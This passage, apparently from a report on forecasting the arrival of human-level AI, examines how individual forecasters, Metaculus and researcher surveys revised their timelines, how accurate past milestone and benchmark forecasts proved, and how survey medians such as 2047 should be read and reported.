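All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing them, though Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views.

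The August forecasts were also explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as technically feasible. Earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of the authors had not been allowing for them. An author who had allowed for slowdowns would give an earlier date under the new definition without changing their mind. The August dates were only slightly earlier, so the new definition could account for some or all of the shift.

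Another input was the scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. A forecaster who thinks events are behind the scenario can still move a date earlier if events are less far behind than before.

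### The revision of November 2026

The group's newest update contains a much larger revision. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, defined roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. By November 10, every author thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

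The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress at the company was about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

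This revision makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of a changed method. In one calculation, the group kept the old model and its input ranges but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining futures was February 2027. The dates became later when the group also required the futures to match a smaller effect of 1.2 in May. Simple extrapolations that did not use the full model gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

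But a model that assigned the evidence such a low probability may be wrong in other ways, and the few simulated futures that fit the evidence may not predict later events well. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error and reached no strong conclusion. METR's estimate is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true speedup is near the bottom of that range, the dates should have moved less.

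Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Data from other companies suggest the opposite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so both findings could be right, but for different companies and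 kinds of work.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of development, so a careful reader should have made a large part of the revision months earlier. If so, the November shift was partly a delayed response to older information, like the slow reactions Nordhaus found in economic forecasts. But thezvi worries that some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

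### Moravec and Legg

The roboticist Hans Moravec's date for human-level robots barely moved between 1988 and 1999, judging by the most similar milestones in his books. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots with human intelligence to be common within 50 years, or by about 2038. In *Robot* (1999), he expected robots to reach human level by around 2040. People sometimes say that his 1988 prediction for human-level AI was 2010, which would make the slip rate 2.7. But the 2010 date was for a $10 million supercomputer with the computing power of a human brain, so the 30-year delay comes from comparing hardware with intelligence.

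Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is known for not changing his timeline. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he again left his forecast of human-level AI unchanged. The forecast was a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Its median is about 2027. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 50% chance by 2028.

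Legg kept the same date for 12 years, which is close to what a consistent forecaster would have done. The 2011 curve gave about a 23% chance that human-level AI would arrive before the interview. Removing that probability and rescaling the rest moves the median to about 2029. Legg's date was therefore about a year earlier than elapsed time alone would justify, which makes sense if progress over those years was roughly what Legg had expected or slightly better.

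### A platform's moving median

On Metaculus, anyone can forecast a question, revise the forecast or stop visiting at any time. The published median gives more weight to recent forecasts, but it still draws on both people who follow the news and people who last checked the question long ago. Comparing medians from two dates is therefore not the same as asking one group twice or surveying a new sample.

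Old forecasts can delay a change in the median and then make it sudden. Suppose 100 people forecast 2045. Sixty never return, and the other 40 later switch to 2030. The unweighted median stays at 2045 even though every active forecaster has moved 15 years earlier. If 21 newcomers then forecast 2030, 61 of the 121 forecasts give that year, and the median jumps to 2030 without anyone changing their mind that day. Giving recent forecasts more weight shortens the delay but makes the median depend more on who has forecast recently.

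A team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament cited a Metaculus median that moved six years earlier during 2022. That shift could reflect either process, as well as real changes of mind. Only the histories of individual accounts could distinguish these explanations.

The exact conditions for settling a question also matter, because forecasters do not always follow them. The AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo's 30% in 2018 answered a Metaculus question about machines reaching parity with human intelligence. Kokotajlo had read it as asking about something like TED-AI, although the question might be settled sooner. In 2020, Lifland gave a median of 2041 for a different Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, and thinks a median for AGI would probably have been later. The median for either question may therefore be a date for an easier milestone than AGI.

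### Who publishes a timeline

People who publish their timelines repeatedly are a small and unusual group. Most have made AI forecasting part of their work, whereas few of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had thought a great deal about HLMI dates. In 2021, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI and AI safety, reasoning that those who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the field.

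Forecasters also influence each other. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, at least partly because Lifland spent time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2029 to 2027 in 2022, the year Kokotajlo joined OpenAI, and it's impossible to tell from the record how much of the change came from inside information and how much from new colleagues. In August 2026, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher.

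Despite this influence, the two authors' dates for TED-AI did not move closer together. A reader of the August update pointed this out in a comment to Lifland and colleagues, and Lifland called it somewhat concerning. Both authors then came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 because of the METR report.

An audience may add further pressure, since public forecasters have reasons both to avoid looking inconsistent and to show an open mind. The AI Futures Project's spring 2026 update opens with a reminder that the group had promised to revise in both directions. Published reasons can also be incomplete. Lifland admits forgetting exactly why the date moved in early 2024.

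Even careful forecasters give noisy answers. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's spring update, one reader first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, which is the answer an anonymous survey would have recorded. After more thought, they corrected this and said their views were not very stable.

The forecasters who moved to 2027 in November had read the same report, and many had read each other's writing, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be. It is also weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher would have answered that month.

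## Whether revisions improved accuracy, and how to read a survey median

A revision makes a forecast more useful only if it moves the date closer to when the milestone is reached. Nobody can check this yet for HLMI or FAOL, because neither has arrived. AI has reached some nearer milestones, but researchers had forecast very few of those twice.

### Milestones with two forecasts

One milestone in the surveys is beating professional game testers at a set of Atari video games. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave this a 50% chance by late 2033. Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents in autumn 2019, and the 50% date was 2024. In March 2020, DeepMind published Agent57, which met the milestone.

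The revision cut the error from nearly 14 years to about four, but the later forecast was worse relative to the true wait. The 2016 respondents expected a wait almost five times as long as the true one. The 2019 respondents answered only five or six months before the announcement and still expected to wait more than four years, about ten times the true wait.

A forecast can also improve by moving later. In 2016, researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by mid-2020, and in 2019 they expected it by late 2022. Zhang and colleagues did not count this milestone as met by January 2022, so the later forecast was closer, no matter when AI met the milestone. Some of the improvement may come from the stricter wording of the 2019 question.

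The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat top players at Texas hold 'em by mid-2021, and a system called Pluribus did so in July 2019. The 2019 survey then left the question out, so there is no revised forecast for poker.

By January 2022, AI had reached fewer milestones than the 2016 forecasts implied, even though the forecasts for Atari and poker look too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied 3.9 milestones by then, and AI had reached two. The 2019 forecasts implied 1.65, and AI had reached one. Neither gap is statistically significant. For the 2016 forecasts, the expected range was one to seven milestones.

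The count is the fairer test because a milestone forecast for 2033 can be on a 2022 list of successes only if it came early, while milestones that are running late have no arrival date to compare with the forecast. But the count can miss milestones that were already feasible, since the 2016 question was about feasibility and labs don't demonstrate everything they could do. Zhang and colleagues thought that some of the other milestones might already be feasible.

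A larger count should now be possible. Grace and colleagues report that the 2016 respondents expected 20 of their 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026.

### Forecasts that events overtook

Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's 2025 study of accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Their forecasts were too low even after months of argument and revision in 2022.

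The institute's LEAP panel made a similar mistake in late 2025. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, solving five problems in a set of only 15. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so the improvement looks smaller than the scores suggest.

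In spring 2026, LEAP asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four-fifths of the increase in the median expert forecast for the rest of the year.

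The experts' answers also imply that the horizon's growth will slow sharply. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. But they expected the horizon to reach eight hours only by 2030, which means doubling about every three years after 2026. If the horizon instead kept doubling every seven months from its level in May, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

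Examples like these exaggerate how often forecasters are too pessimistic. A forecast of 33% by 2030 can turn out too low within days, but nobody can show it was too high until 2030 is over. A fairer test uses questions that all end on the same day. AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, ran such a survey on AI in 2025, and Epoch AI compared the median answers of the survey's 421 participants with the outcomes.

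| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
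| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Participants underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, their usual growth assumptions would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

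These were unusual forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Participants who expected it later did just as well on benchmarks, though the AI Futures Project notes that the group's success would naively suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. People can agree on next year's scores and disagree about how much those scores matter, so accuracy on benchmarks doesn't show whose HLMI date is better.

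### Two Millennium Prize Problems

The largest recent surprise was in mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

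About a year later, AI solved one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the equations describing how fluids flow can sometimes "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude to find a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

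A 60% chance by the end of 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. By that measure, the first solution was roughly a one-in-17 event, and a second followed within weeks. But experts disagreed widely. A quarter had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter 10% or less.

LEAP's question is technically still open, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says this rule led him to give only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Even 2030 is uncertain. The only earlier award came more than seven years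 after publication, and the Clay Institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The same low number could come from very different beliefs. Some panelists gave low probabilities because of the two-year rule, and they may still score well. Others thought current AI could not produce the deep new ideas these problems need, and they were wrong about the technology even if the two-year rule makes their forecast look accurate. People also drop the conditions when they quote the number. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the superforecasters' 10% as a forecast for the end of 2026, a year before the question's first date.

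This excuse doesn't apply to forecasts about mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, AI researchers expected solving long-standing problems, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, to become feasible for AI in 27 years, in 2050. The researchers expected proofs good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years. A new sample of researchers in 2019 had already put such proofs 12 years earlier than the 2016 sample did. That revision was in the right direction, but the date given in 2023 was still around two decades too late.

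Forecasters who followed the subject more closely were also surprised. In June 2026, a Metaculus (2024) question about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem had a median of December 2035, though it had only 17 forecasters and stricter conditions, including that the AI must work independently. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that forecasters still expected it in 2035 one week before the announcement and two months after the Navier–Stokes proof.

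### Should readers subtract more years?

A consistent forecaster can't predict which way their own probabilities will move on average. But if survey dates keep moving earlier and AI keeps beating forecasts, readers may reasonably suspect that survey respondents are not consistent, and may want to adjust today's median to an earlier date.

The case for subtracting years from a survey median is that respondents may react too slowly to news, as Nordhaus found economic forecasters did. The HLMI date has moved earlier in three successive surveys, and the mathematics forecasts were wrong by decades. If respondents take in only part of the news each time, some of their next revision is predictable.

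To see how large the correction should be, suppose that respondents start at a date M₀ and the evidence supports a date D, but they move only a fraction a of the way. Their new date is

M₁ = M₀ + a(D − M₀), so D = M₀ + (M₁ − M₀)/a.

Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI median moved from 2060 to 2047. If respondents made three-quarters of the revision the evidence warranted (a = 0.75), the evidence supported a date of about 2043. If they made half of it (a = 0.5), the evidence supported 2034. If they overreacted (a > 1), it supported a date later than 2047. Nobody has measured a for AI researchers, so the size and even the direction of the correction are guesses.

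One can at least check whether past trends would have predicted the next survey's results. The table compares two simple forecasts, one of no change and one that continues the last revision at the same yearly rate.

| Survey | Actual median | Expecting no change | Continuing the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | 2047 | 2060 | 2060 |
| HLMI, 2024 | 2042 | 2047 | 2034 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 2116 | 2164 | 2170 |
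| FAOL, 2024 | 2098 | 2116 | 2068 |

Continuing the trend did worse in three of the four cases and made almost no difference in the other. Continuing it at half the rate would have beaten both rules in 2024, with predictions of about 2041 for HLMI and 2092 for FAOL. That fits the idea that people react slowly. But half is easy to choose after seeing the answers, and the two successes come from the same survey, whose respondents had all seen the same news.

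The main weakness of the case is that its evidence does not come from separate episodes. The revisions of 2023 and 2024 both followed the rapid improvement of language models, as did many of the benchmark surprises. When hundreds of researchers move their forecasts earlier for the same reason, we learn little about whether the next development will also surprise them.

Earlier trends also reversed. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports answers collected around 2012, gives an overall median of 2040 for a milestone they also called HLMI. Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey gave 2061, although the people and the wording were different. Zhang and colleagues, who knew of 19 surveys on human-level AI going back to 1972, observed that forecasts had moved later since 2016, and their own panel of 49 also moved its forecasts later. Following that trend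 in 2019 would have meant expecting later dates, but forecasts began to move much earlier shortly afterward.

Individual forecasters have reversed too: Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

The choice of period matters enormously. If the slip rate stays constant, the forecast date meets the calendar after

years remaining ÷ (1 − slip rate).

In October 2023, the median forecast date for HLMI was about 23 years away. If that date had kept moving 11 years earlier per year, as it had over the previous year, it would have arrived after 1.9 years, in September 2025, which passed without HLMI. At the 2016 to 2023 rate of 1.9 years earlier per year, it would arrive in late 2031, and at the 2016 to 2022 rate of 0.2 years earlier per year, in about 2043. At the panel's rate of 4.2 years later per year, it would never arrive, because the date recedes faster than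 time passes.

Nor would subtracting a few years deal with the 17-year gap between the two framings.

It is also unclear whether errors about nearer milestones carry over to HLMI. Zhang and colleagues found almost no relationship between the dates a person gave for nearer milestones and the date they gave for HLMI. AI may master problems with checkable answers much sooner than researchers expected and still take a long time to master physical work, which HLMI includes.

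Better evidence would come from dozens of milestones in several fields of AI, each forecast at least twice in the same wording. They would have to include some that AI has not reached and cover periods of both slow and fast progress. An analyst would estimate the correction from one set of milestones and test it on later ones. If the corrected dates were clearly more accurate, readers would have good reason to apply the correction to similar forecasts. Applying it to HLMI would also require evidence that people who underestimate progress on near-term milestones give HLMI dates that are too late. Until then, a reader who thinks HLMI will come sooner than the surveys suggest should argue from evidence about AI itself, not from the direction of past revisions.

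### Reading a median of 2047

Someone in December 2026 might read that AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047. That year is the pooled forecast from the October 2023 survey, and a different reading of the survey can give a considerably different year.

| Reading of the 2023 survey | Date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, all answers | 2047 |
| HLMI, fixed-probabilities framing only | 2040 |
| HLMI, fixed-years framing only | 2057 |
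| HLMI, all answers, after three uneventful years | About 2052 |
| FAOL, all answers | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know which framing is more accurate, so neither 2040 nor 2057 is the "real" answer. The published date combines them, which is reasonable, but the answer is still 2040 or 2057 depending on how the question is asked.

The fourth row adjusts for elapsed time. On the pooled curve, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, which implies about 8% by now. Half of the remaining 92% is 46%, so the new median is where the old curve reaches 54% (8% plus 46%). The curve rises from 50% in 2047 to about 60% in 2060, or roughly 0.8 points a year, so the extra four points take about five years. Someone who held the pooled beliefs of 2023 and had since learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived should now have a median of 2052.

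The 2023 survey's median was 2047. The December 2024 survey gave 2042, before the proofs of 2026. Elapsed time pushes the 2023 date later and news has pushed it earlier, so repeating 2047 today amounts to assuming that the two effects cancel out. It is more accurate to present 2047 as what researchers thought in 2023 and to quote the newest survey next to it.

Past revisions can be used to estimate how far another survey might move the median. The largest shift to an earlier date between two HLMI surveys was 13 years, and the largest shift to a later date, in the panel of 49, was 14 years. Applying these shifts to the 2047 median gives a range of 2034 to 2061, and the next survey's median, 2042, fell inside it. The range is only a rough guide, though, because it is based on so few revisions.

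For many decisions, the median is the wrong number to use. Someone planning a policy that must work until 2035 needs the probability of HLMI by 2035, which is roughly 30% on the 2023 curve (20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047). A planner who considered only the 2047 median would overlook that risk.

### Why past revisions are not a margin of error

The range from 2034 to 2061 describes how unstable the survey answers have been. It doesn't tell us how close they are to the year when HLMI will arrive. Call that year T. Suppose respondents share an error b and each survey adds some noise e. The two medians are then

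T + b + e₁ and T + b + e₂.

The revision is the second forecast minus the first, which equals e₂ − e₁ because the true year and the shared error cancel. Revisions therefore can't be used to measure the shared error, however many are collected. If respondents correct part of that error between surveys, the revision shows how much they corrected but not how much is left.

Stable forecasts can be less accurate than forecasts that change a lot. If a milestone arrives in 2035, a group that first said 2060 and later 2061 would be wrong by 25 and 26 years, while a group that first said 2030 and later 2042 would be wrong by 5 and 7.

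The median HLMI forecast moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which showed only that two samples of researchers gave similar answers. A reader who treated that change as a margin of error would have expected HLMI between 2059 and 2061, but the median in the next survey was 2047.

A confidence interval around a survey median covers only the uncertainty from asking a limited number of people, so it doesn't show how accurate the median is. Grace and colleagues point out that their interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, not because they agreed more. If 100,000 researchers had answered, the interval would be tiny, but the median date could still be wrong by decades.

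The respondents' own probabilities are the best available description of how uncertain they are about the date. These probabilities have to include both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Each accounted for about half of the variation in expert forecasts in LEAP's first three waves, according to Murphy and colleagues, so a range that shows only how the experts' medians differ leaves out much of the uncertainty. Even the full distribution is only as good as the respondents' judgment, which we can test only on milestones whose outcomes are known.

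### What a survey should report

Organizers could make repeated surveys much easier to interpret by publishing probabilities for the same calendar years each time, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060. If the probability of the event happening by 2040 rises from 35% to 45%, that is a revision regardless of when the surveys took place. They should still give the median year, along with the exact survey dates and the years when the pooled probability reaches 10% and 90%.

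Survey reports should give separate results for each framing, and for HLMI and FAOL. When organizers change a question, they can give the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the rest. If Zhang and colleagues had done this with their milestone question in 2019, they could have measured how much the new wording delayed the dates.

Organizers should also invite earlier respondents back and report their answers separately from those of new people. For the returning group, the most useful figures are how many people moved their estimates earlier, moved them later, or kept them the same, and the size of the typical revision. Comparing the first answers of people who returned with those of people who didn't would show whether the returning group had become unrepresentative. Asking a small random subset again after a few weeks would show how much people's answers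 vary when there has been no important news.

To measure accuracy, survey organizers have to keep a record of every milestone, including those that AI has reached and those they later drop. Each milestone needs a rule for deciding when it has happened. Where official recognition takes years, as with the Millennium Prize, organizers should ask separately when AI will produce a correct proof and when the Clay Mathematics Institute will accept it. They could then score the first forecast without waiting for the institute's decision.

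Finally, publishing anonymous individual answers and the analysis code would let other researchers apply one pooling method to every survey in a series. Readers could then see whether a new date reflects changed beliefs or a changed calculation. A survey that did all of this could report, for example, that 120 of 200 returning researchers moved their HLMI date earlier, 50 moved it later and 30 didn't change it, with a typical move of four years earlier. It could also report that new respondents gave the same median as returning ones.
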